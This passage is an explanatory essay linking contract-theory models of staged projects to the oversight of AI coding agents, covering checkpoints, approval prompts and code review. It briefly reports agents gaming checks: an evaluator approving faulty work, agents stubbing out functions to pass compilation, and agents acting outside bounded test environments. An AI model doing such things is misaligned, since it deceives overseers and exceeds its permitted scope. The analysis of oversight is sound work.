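The b/D part compensates her for the benefit she gives up by working. The b × (T − t) part is there because success ends the project, and with it her chance to divert money for the time remaining. Without it, she would do better to delay. The foundation's expected profit is

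(P − c/D) × (1 − e^(−DT)) − bT

The first term is the project's value multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. The second is the chemist's expected reward. She could divert money until the deadline and gain bT, so an offer that keeps her working has to be worth that much to her. A longer deadline makes success more likely but costs the foundation another $0.5 million a year in expected reward. The foundation does best with a deadline of T = (1/D) × ln((DP − c)/b), which is 1.39 years, or about 17 months. The reward falls from $1.19 million at the start to $0.5 million on the last day. On average, the foundation earns $0.81 million and the chemist $0.69 million. One project in four reaches the deadline unfinished, and the foundation stops it even though it knows that more work would succeed.

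This waste occurs because the foundation cannot fine the chemist. If it could charge her $0.5 million for each year without a result and pay her slightly more than $0.5 million for success, she would always work, and the foundation would not need a deadline.

### One hard step or two easier ones

The foundation might learn more about the chemist's effort by dividing the job, so that she first finds a compound that sticks to steel and then turns it into a coating that lasts. *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) compares one hard breakthrough, arriving at rate D, with two easier ones in sequence, each arriving at rate S. The first of the easier breakthroughs has no value by itself, but both sides can see it and a court can verify it.

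If the foundation could see her effort, it would need no deadline, and only the average cost would matter. The hard route is worth P − c/D and the divided route P − 2c/S. With D = 1 and S = 2, both are worth $2 million. If dividing the work slows it so that S = 1.6, the divided route is worth $1.75 million, a loss of $0.25 million. Kim calls this loss the efficiency effect. It never favors splitting, because he assumes that the divided route is never faster on average.

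A deadline changes the comparison in two ways. These are the chances of finishing in time when D = 1 and S = 2, for a chemist who works throughout:

| Route | Six-month deadline | Two-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One hard breakthrough | 39% | 86% |
| Two easier ones, same deadline | 26% | 91% |
| Two easier ones, with six months added after the first | 50% | 95% |

With little time left, two breakthroughs are less likely than one, even if each is easier. Kim calls this the deadline effect. The last row adds the monitoring effect, in which the foundation sees that she has found the compound, so it can safely give her longer to finish.

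The value of splitting near the deadline therefore depends on the length of that extension, *x*. In the last moments, pursuing the hard breakthrough yields $3 million at a rate of one a year. Pursuing the first easier one yields, at a rate of two a year, the right to spend *x* more years on the second. That right is worth (3 − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−2x)), where 0.5 is the expected cost of the second part. Splitting is better if

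2 × 2.5 × (1 − e^(−2x)) ≥ 3

which holds once *x* is at least 0.46 years. Kim proves that in this equal-efficiency case, if splitting is best at the deadline, it is best from the start too.

The extension also rewards the chemist for the first part. She will keep working only if finding the compound is worth b/S more to her than not having found it yet. Each extra year of funding is worth b to her, so the best contract extends the deadline by 1/S, or half a year. That is more than 0.46 years, so the foundation should split the project throughout. With the best deadline for the first part, about 16 months, the foundation earns $1.02 million on average instead of $0.81 million.

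For less valuable projects, the required extension is longer and half a year may not be enough. With the other figures unchanged, Kim's formulas give four ranges of payoff. Below $1.5 million, the foundation should not start. Between $1.5 million and about $1.65 million, it should have the chemist try for the hard breakthrough throughout. Between about $1.65 million and about $2.39 million, she should look for the compound first and, if she has not found it by an intermediate date, switch to a last attempt at the whole coating. Above that, splitting the project throughout is best.

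Splitting can be worthwhile even if it makes the project somewhat slower. On the same figures, it does as well as the single hard breakthrough when S is about 1.75, where the two parts together take 14% longer on average. At S = 1.6, splitting throughout earns the foundation only $0.66 million. A mixture of the two routes might do better than either. Kim solves only the cases where the loss from splitting is small (S above about 1.82 with these figures) or large (S below about 1.58). When the loss is large and the payoff high, the best contract begins with the hard route because it is faster, switches to the divided route in the middle so the foundation can monitor the agent, and returns to the hard route as the deadline approaches.

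Kim suggests that this explains why sponsors divide applied research, which has a large payoff relative to its cost, into stages, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds basic research through grants for a single, defined project. The evidence is thin, because regulators require drug trials to have phases and firms would divide that work whatever its returns.

### When the chemist reports her own progress

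Often the foundation cannot tell whether the first breakthrough has happened. It may lack the expertise, or checking may cost too much. In a 2006 survey cited by Green and Taylor, 86% of software practitioners had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. The main part of their paper models a project that needs two breakthroughs, which arrive at the same rate. Only the agent sees the first, and the principal can verify only the finished product.

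A single deadline now works badly. At S = 2, a chemist with no compound and five weeks left has a 1.6% chance of making both breakthroughs in time, so she will stop trying and divert the money. The foundation would like to end the project at that point, but if it dismisses everyone who has not found the compound, everyone will claim to have found it.

The foundation could pay her to tell the truth. A chemist who admits to having nothing would leave with the amount she could have gained by diverting money until the deadline. This removes the reason to lie and saves the foundation the running costs. Green and Taylor show that it can do better still by keeping her at work, with a contract in three parts:

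1. The foundation funds the work until a soft deadline and asks for no reports before then. If the chemist finishes the coating, she earns a reward that shrinks with time.
2. At the soft deadline, it asks whether she has found the compound. If she says yes, she gets a short hard deadline for finishing.
3. If she says no, she goes on probation. The foundation keeps paying but may end the project at any moment, at a constant rate. If she reports the compound during probation, she gets the same short hard deadline.

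With a payoff of $3 million and S = 2, the soft deadline comes after about 11 months, and the hard deadline gives her just under nine more months. During probation, the foundation has about an 11% chance of ending the project each month. Instead of drawing lots every month, it can secretly pick a random final date when probation begins.

The hard deadline is short enough that lying gains a chemist nothing. If she falsely says she has the compound, she can divert money for nine months, which is worth about $0.37 million to her. Honesty is worth the same, because on probation the project also lasts nine months on average if she finds nothing. If the foundation gave a year to everyone who claimed to have the compound, a false claim would be worth $0.5 million, and she would lie. A chemist who really has the compound has a 77% chance of finishing within nine months, so she would rather take the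 hard deadline than risk dismissal on probation.

This protection hurts honest chemists, because 23% of those who report the compound at the soft deadline or later run out of time. A foundation that could verify the report would give them longer. Probation also ends good projects by chance, but it is still better than a fixed date, because a chemist without the compound keeps looking for it as long as she might still have time to use it.

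The formulas in the two papers allow a comparison of four ways to buy the same coating. All amounts are averages in millions of dollars:

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing | Chemist's gain | Foundation's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard breakthrough | 75% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Two easier ones, both sides see the first | 86% | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Two easier ones, only the chemist sees the first | 85% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
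| Two easier ones, nobody sees the first | 86% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With these figures, the foundation loses almost all the advantage of dividing the project if it cannot verify the first part. Few extra projects fail, and the loss comes mainly from having to pay the chemist more to tell the truth. Unverified reports are still worth a little, as the last two rows show, and Green and Taylor prove that this holds for any two-stage project worth starting.

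They also find that making reporting slightly burdensome, for example by requiring a long form, helps the principal. An agent who lies always has to fill in the form, while an honest agent who finishes before the soft deadline never does. The principal also gains from making the first part moderately harder than the second, because the contract allows more time for the first.

Real funders do something loosely similar. NIH warns researchers that they may lose funding for a period if a progress report is extremely late, without saying when or how much. Green and Taylor interpret this vagueness as a form of soft deadline, but they know of no funder that openly sets random ones. A foundation would also find it hard to tell an honest researcher that it had ended her project at random.

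### Setbacks that only the agent sees

*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) models a contractor who needs a fixed span of uninterrupted work, say a year, to finish a project. Setbacks arrive at random and destroy all progress, as when engineers discover that a design cannot work. If a setback occurs every two years on average, the expected time to finish a one-year project is about 1.3 years. The sponsor sees neither the setbacks nor the effort, so a contractor can waste three months and then blame a setback, or hide a real one and stop working.

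In the best contract, the sponsor pays the running costs and gives the contractor a time budget. On delivery, the contractor receives a fixed fee and a bonus proportional to the time left. A setback does not change the budget if at least a year remains, which is enough time to start again. If less than a year remains, the sponsor randomly either cancels the project or extends the budget to a full year. The chance of an extension equals the share of a year that remains, so a contractor with three months left has a 25% chance. These odds leave the expected time unchanged, and the contractor gains nothing by inventing a setback or delaying a report of one.

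The same thing can happen again in the new year, so a project can run far past its first schedule and still end with nothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that overruns and cancellations are to some degree unavoidable even under good management. Their main example is the FBI's case-management software, which the bureau cancelled in 2005 after spending $170 million. The FBI's director blamed the type of contract, which reimbursed costs and added an award fee. That type is the best one in the model, which makes his explanation doubtful but doesn't show that the FBI managed the project well. Overruns can be of any length in the model, so one late project is hardly evidence for or against the model.

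The lottery also has to be credible. After a late setback, the sponsor would always rather extend than cancel, because the project is still worth finishing. If nobody can verify the odds, fewer projects succeed and each is worth less to the sponsor. Feng and colleagues find that the sponsor then commits more time at the start, to make it less likely that the lottery is needed.

### Funding that stops too early

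In the models so far, everyone knows that the project can succeed. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) drops this assumption. An entrepreneur's idea is either good or worthless, and each period of work without success lowers the estimated chance that it is good. Suppose a good idea succeeds at a rate of one a year and pays $10 million, and a year's work costs $1 million. The investor and entrepreneur together should continue as long as the chance that the idea is good is above 10%, because at 10% the expected gain of $1 million a year just covers the cost.

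But the entrepreneur can divert the whole $1 million, so the expected gain must repay the investor's $1 million and leave the entrepreneur at least as much as she could have taken. Funding therefore stops by the time the chance that the idea is good falls to 20%. If the idea starts with even odds and is fully funded, that chance falls to 20% after about 17 months and to 10% after about 26. Stopping at 20% gives up a one-in-nine chance of success in the months between.

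The investor has a further problem if it can see how the worker uses the money but cannot prove it in court. If she diverts a year's funding, the investor learns nothing bad about the idea, so it will be willing to fund her again, as in Gebhardt's model of start-ups. The only remedy is to release money more and more slowly as the project's prospects get worse.

Bergemann and Hege find that both sides do better if the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur uses the money. The investor then treats each failure as bad news about the idea, as Gebhardt's less-informed investor does, and stops funding at a definite date. Funding still ends too soon, because the entrepreneur also gains from knowing more about the project than the investor does.

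### When everyone can see progress

Visible progress does not remove moral hazard, because a principal who sees poor results may not know whether the agent was lazy or unlucky. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a project whose distance from completion changes with the agent's effort and with random shocks, and both sides can always see that distance. The principal ties pay to progress to encourage effort. This exposes the agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that risk.

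For the principal, the result is the same as if effort cost more. The cost of effort is multiplied by

1 + k × a × r × σ²

where k measures how steeply the agent's cost rises with effort, a its aversion to risk, r the interest rate and σ the size of the random shocks. In the example that Bonatti and colleagues plot, the factor is five. The principal therefore asks for less effort at every point and abandons the project sooner than if it could see effort. For any given run of luck, a project that succeeds takes longer. If the principal can also choose the target, it chooses a less ambitious one.

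Rewarding progress can also encourage recklessness. In one version of the model, the agent can secretly use a faster method that is more likely to destroy the project. Far from completion, the best contract lets the agent take the risk and does not punish failure. Near completion, the principal has more to lose, so the contract penalises failure and reduces the reward for progress, since a strong reward would make the risky method more tempting. Under the conditions Bonatti and colleagues analyse, effort drops suddenly when the terms change, then rises until the end.

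### Paying at the end or along the way

Backloaded pay is a reward held until the whole project succeeds. A simple example with two phases shows why models with one agent favour it. In each phase, an agent who works succeeds half the time, while an agent who diverts the money always fails but gains $10,000. To make work worthwhile in the second phase, the principal has to pay $20,000 for success, so an agent who reaches that phase expects to gain $10,000.

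That expectation already provides half the $20,000 reward the agent needs for succeeding in the first phase. If the principal ignores it and pays $20,000 for each success, the average cost is $15,000. If the principal counts it, paying $10,000 for the first success and $20,000 for the second is enough. Paying nothing for the first and $40,000 for the second also works. Both schemes cost $10,000 on average. If a different agent does the second phase, the gains from that phase cannot motivate the first agent, and the average cost goes back to $15,000.

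The last two schemes cost the same, so backloading neither saves nor loses money in this example. Green and Taylor, Kim, and Feng and colleagues all use this equivalence to put every payment at the end. The equivalence depends on both sides being indifferent to risk and equally patient. Backloading is better when the principal cannot verify the first success, because an agent could collect the $10,000 milestone payment with a false report but could not collect the $40,000 without a finished product.

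Agents with little cash are rarely as patient as their principals. Suppose the final $40,000 is certain but two years away, the principal can borrow at 5%, and the agent pays 20%. The promise costs the principal about $36,300 in today's money but is worth only about $27,800 to the agent. Paying some of it earlier would leave both better off, even though it weakens the incentive to finish. In Bonatti and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal. A single payment at the end then works as well as a series of payments along the way, because the agent can borrow against it to cover living costs.

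A firm that cannot borrow may have to stop work before it earns the reward, which is one reason a principal might accept something like SpaceX's early payments from NASA. In models where the agent has no money, the principal avoids this problem by paying the running costs throughout and holding back only the reward. A principal can do the same in practice by reimbursing wages and materials as the work proceeds and withholding the firm's profit until delivery. The principal then bears the cost if the project fails, and it needs a deadline or a spending cap because the agent can divert the money meant for the work.

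## Coding agents: plans, checks and human approval between steps

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI agent that reads code, edits files and runs commands on a computer. In the contract theory models, the principal mainly worries that the agent will stop working. Someone who gives a programming job to a coding agent worries more that it will build the wrong thing, or build the right thing badly. But a test can check the code in seconds, and a developer can undo a bad change almost at once.

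### From a request to a finished change

Suppose a developer wants customers of an online shop to be able to reset a forgotten password. A typical job goes through these phases:

| Phase | What the AI agent produces | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of the files to change and the order of work | The developer approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes |
| Steps | One piece at a time, such as the reset email and then the page for a new password | Automated tests; the AI agent repairs what fails |
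| Review | The whole change, with a description | Another developer or a second AI agent reads it and comments |
| Merge | The same change, with any corrections | A person or an automatic rule accepts it |

Programmers call the proposed change a pull request. Merging it adds it to the shared code, and reverting it takes it out again.

Many tools also stop in the middle of a step to ask permission to run a command, such as one that deletes a folder. These prompts limit the AI agent's actions, whereas tests and reviews check its results. Most of these gates send work back for repair and rarely end it, like the product-development gates that never kill a project. This makes more sense for coding agents because another attempt often takes little time or money.

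### What a check between steps is worth

Suppose a job has five phases, the AI agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and a mistake in any phase ruins the result. Without checks, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

If a perfect gate follows each phase, the AI agent can retry that phase until it passes. With an 80% chance of success per attempt, each phase takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the five-phase job takes 6.25 phase-runs. If failures show only at the end, the agent has to repeat all five phases and needs about three full attempts, or about 15 phase-runs.

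If each gate instead misses a quarter of the failures, then out of 100 attempts at a phase it accepts 80 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 94% of accepted phases are sound. The chance that all five phases are sound is (80 ÷ 85)⁵, or 74%. The last column below shows the effect of adding a perfect check at the end, which sends a bad job back to the start.

| Failures each gate misses | All five accepted phases are sound | Phase-runs until all five pass | Phase-runs until the final check passes |
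|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| A quarter | 74% | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Half | 55% | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| All | 33% | 5.0 | 15.3 |

A gate that misses a quarter of failures still saves almost half the work. But the third column falls from top to bottom, so the job seems to go faster as the gates get weaker, and a manager who counts only accepted phases would prefer no gates.

These figures assume that each retry has an independent 80% chance of success. But an AI agent that misreads a requirement may misread it every time. If the agent always succeeds at four out of five kinds of phase and always fails at the fifth, retrying doesn't help, and the gate is useful only for showing that a person needs to step in.

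### How long a phase can be

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the organisation METR, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time a human needs.

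METR put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By May it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

On a curve of this kind, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Take a 50% horizon of 16 hours and suppose that the 80% horizon is two hours, a made-up figure. The odds of success on a task of *t* hours are then (16 ÷ *t*)^(2/3). This is what happens to a job that would take a person ten hours, with perfect gates and retries:

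| Length of each phase | Phases | Success per phase | Work done, in human hours | Gate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 | 58% | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 80% | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 86% | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 91% | 11.0 | 22.0 |

Dividing the job into five phases saves almost five hours of work. Dividing it into twenty saves another hour and a half but adds about sixteen gate decisions. If an automated test makes the decisions, short phases add almost no effort. If a person makes them, a few long phases may be better, although the person then has more to read after each one.

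The undivided job succeeds 58% of the time, compared with the 33% that comes from multiplying five chances of 80%. The multiplication assumes that every mistake survives to the end, so it is too pessimistic for an AI agent that is good at finding and correcting its own mistakes. As models improve, they can also complete longer phases at the same success rate, so developers may have good reason to remove gates.

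### A builder and an evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of using three AI agents to build whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expanded the request into a product description, a builder wrote the code, and an evaluator tested it. Rajasekaran kept technical detail out of the plan because a mistake there would have spread through all the later work.

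The builder worked in "sprints", each covering one feature. Before each sprint, the builder and evaluator negotiated a "sprint contract" that defined what finished work would look like. The builder proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. The builder started writing code only after they had exchanged files and reached agreement. The contract for one sprint, on an editor for video-game levels, had 27 criteria.

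After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the builder received a list of faults to fix.

Rajasekaran tested the system by asking for a program for making retro video games. A single AI agent using Claude Opus 4.5 produced an attractive program, but its games did not respond to the player. The three AI agents planned 16 features in ten sprints and delivered a game he could play, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump. Their run cost over 20 times as much. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which compares the cost of reaching a sound result, because the cheaper run never reached one. Some of the extra money also paid for a more ambitious product.

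At first, the evaluator found real faults, then gave reasons why they did not matter and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before its grades seemed reasonable. He also found that AI agents praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a builder critical of itself.

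When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. He kept the planner, because without it the builder attempted less. The system then built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The builder worked for more than two of those hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as clips that users could not drag along the timeline. After the first repairs, it found that the recording button did not record.

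In his view, each part of such a system rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and those assumptions go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the same argument. The sprints compensated for a weakness in the worker, so they lost their purpose when the weakness faded. That improvement alone would not remove the need for a gate that exists to limit the principal's loss. His evidence is also limited, because he judged the results himself and his runs with and without sprints built different programs.

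Experiments outside coding also suggest that checks help weaker models more. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system for office and desktop tasks that counts a step as progress only after a verifier confirms it. The system raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%, but that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 only from 75.2% to 78.9%. It also includes a planner and a memory, so the checks probably account for only part of each gain.

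### Translating a million lines

Jarred Sumner had much firmer gates when he rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun was written in Zig, a language that leaves it to programmers to release memory correctly, and that mistakes caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner wanted a close translation of 535,496 lines that would behave like the original. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

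| Phase | Work | Check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust, drafted after a three-hour discussion | Reviewing AI agents and Sumner's own reading |
| Trial | 3 of the 1,448 files | Two reviewing AI agents per file |
| Translation | All the files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute | Two reviewing AI agents, but nobody ran the code |
| Compiling | About 16,000 errors | The compiler and two reviewing AI agents |
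| First runs | Simple commands, such as printing the version number | The command works |
| Tests | 972 failing test files at first | Bun's existing tests, on six platforms |
| Merge | The complete translation | Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, then tried the program |

The trial came first, in line with Roberts and Weitzman's argument for starting with cheap, informative work such as seismic tests. But it could not reveal every problem. About two minutes into the full translation, AI agents sharing the same files began running commands that set aside or erased each other's work. Sumner then banned those commands, a restriction he had not foreseen needing.

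In the compiling phase, Sumner told the AI agents to get the code to compile, and some of them replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped within hours. The agents had met that phase's instruction at the expense of the whole project, which can happen when they aim only at the current phase and its test is a poor substitute for the real goal.

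The work took 11 days, with about 64 AI agents running at a time, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He could not read all of the million-line result, which would have taken 2,000 hours, about a working year, at 500 lines an hour. He sampled the code and checked that the reviewing AI agents were catching real errors. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of repairing each case by hand.

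The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, even though the tests contained more than a million individual checks. In one case, an AI agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper number. No later phase did, and the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. A plan with several phases needs a way to track what each one leaves to the next.

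Few projects have gates this good. Bun's tests existed before the translation and worked on both versions, and the old program defined correct behavior. Rajasekaran's AI agents had to invent their own criteria for products that did not exist yet, as people who commission new software usually must.

Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate gates. He merged the code in May but was not yet confident enough to put it in a numbered release. Anthropic nevertheless used the new Bun inside Claude Code from 17 June, before Bun's own official release. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release.

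### How people use approval

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops) at around 10 sessions and in about 9% later.

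Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the AI agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that somebody was watching at that moment. The figures do not measure how many uninterrupted turns users were watching. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

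The agent can also create a gate by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

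Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the same people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, they barely distinguish between the two, and their approval is a weak safeguard. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

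Users may scrutinize plans more because they see few of them, in ordinary language, before there is any work to defend. They can also reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds. Still, the gap between 39% and 3% suggests that human approval is most useful at a few important, easily understood points, with software handling the many small decisions.

AI agents also need limits on their actions, because a clear task does not keep them inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a bounded test, and they acted on systems outside it.

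### Review as the bottleneck

In most companies, the last check on a finished code change is human review, and AI agents strain this check the most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

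Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute much of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number merged or closed without human review grew roughly ninefold, because the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% of a much larger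 total.

Visible quality did not suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss faults that take months to appear or make the code harder to maintain, so He and colleagues can rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, which suggests that a queue had formed.

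Public projects also show little review, although their records are less complete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations that work on AI and found that pull requests with traceable AI use typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every type of change, including those without traceable AI use, so reviewers' limited attention seems to affect human work too.

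### Whether commercial pressure lengthens phases

A company that rewards speed has a reason to make phases longer and gates fewer, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved in that direction. Its median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer had more to judge at a time, and fewer changes reached a human reviewer. The company's target counted merged pull requests, not the attention reviewers gave them, so the company could meet it without noticing these changes in human review.

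Vendors have a similar incentive, because customers want fewer interruptions. Anthropic recommends automatic approval for leaving a model to work for hours on a large task. It scheduled automatic approval to become the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Large business customers still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

Longer phases can also result from better models, as in Rajasekaran's case. Usage data suggest that both causes may contribute. A typical Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth, whereas new models alone should have caused a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and attempting larger tasks, and that the product was improving. The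 longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

Pressure probably does the most harm where its effects appear late. A broken build stops work the same day, so developers keep that check however hurried they are. Reviewing a colleague's change can feel optional for months, because the benefit is a fault that never happens. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, companies will tend to decide under deadline, when a long queue of finished work is already waiting.

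## Proposals to divide AI work into small, checkable tasks

When AI agents produce more work than people can review, one remedy is to give each agent a narrower job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of AI services could still carry out huge projects, including research on AI itself, with each service working on a task of limited scope, time and resources.

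### Drexler's bounded services

Translation is Drexler's clearest example. A translation system turns one text into another and stops. It may need to know history and chemistry to do this well, but extra knowledge does not enlarge the task. Drexler was responding to the worry that any very capable AI would try to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost every goal. He argued that they help only if the goal extends into the future. A system translating one sentence would waste computing time on them, and developers who train for efficiency would tend to train such behaviour away.

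A task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's remark that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

As an example of a larger project, Drexler describes how AI services might design a machine. One service discusses the client's wishes, and another turns them into technical specifications. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. Other services screen the best designs before anyone builds one. Drexler points out that human engineers already divide design work this way, so a single all-purpose system could not avoid the complexity this division involves.

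Drexler gives people different amounts of control over different work. Basic AI research needs little guidance, and people can monitor it from outside without slowing it down. Design involves asking clients what they want. He argues that strategic decisions should stay with people, since speed matters less there and an AI system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he expects that people will have to define new search areas for automated research "for some time to come".

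### Why systems that act may replace systems that wait

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues for autonomy and criticizes the "Tool AI" that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011, a stricter arrangement than Drexler's. A Tool AI only supplies information, as a map application suggests routes, and a person approves and carries out every action.

Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, the program can never become more than twice as fast. The same limit applies to a gate where a person checks an AI agent's work. Suppose the agent works for eight hours and the check takes one. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the check still takes an hour, the whole job takes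 1.8 hours instead of nine, which is only five times faster. The check's share of the time rises from 11% to 56%. The agent's principal therefore gains more by removing the gate as the agent improves.

People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players used computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

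Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients in a fixed trial, and an AI agent gains similarly by choosing its own next experiment. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument depends on the agent using its freedom for the principal, which is not guaranteed in the contract theory models.

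Much of Branwen's objection does not undermine Drexler's proposal, because a service can act and choose its own experiments within its task without waiting for anyone. The objection applies to the gates between tasks, especially those a person has to run. Practice in software supports both writers to some extent. AI agents now work alone for longer, but most of their work still arrives as separate changes that a person can reject.

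Drexler's proposal also depends on training that produces systems that stick to their tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident doesn't show how common this behavior is, but the system involved had a bounded task.

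### Delegating only what the principal can verify

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes "contract-first decomposition" for markets where AI agents hire other AI agents and sometimes people. Under this rule, a principal may delegate a task only if it has a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal splits the task and applies the same test to each part, until every part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

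Smaller pieces of work are easier to verify only if the division separates what a program can check from what it can't. Suppose a shop wants a new website. A program can check whether the payment page accepts five specified cards by trying each one, but it can't check whether the website as a whole is good. Dividing the translation of the product descriptions page by page doesn't help either, because somebody still has to judge whether each page reads well.

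The contract pairs each requirement with its check and with automatic penalties. It also protects the agent, with compensation if the principal cancels and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen outside events, such as the failure of an online service the work depends on or a jump in the price of computing.

Cancellation pay makes it more expensive to abandon a project. In the earlier example, a project costs 10 to explore and 90 to build, and a perfect gate stops seven projects in ten. A cancellation fee of 5 would cut the expected profit from 53 to 49.5. The principal would still stop every bad project, but with a fee above 90, finishing a bad project would be cheaper than cancelling it.

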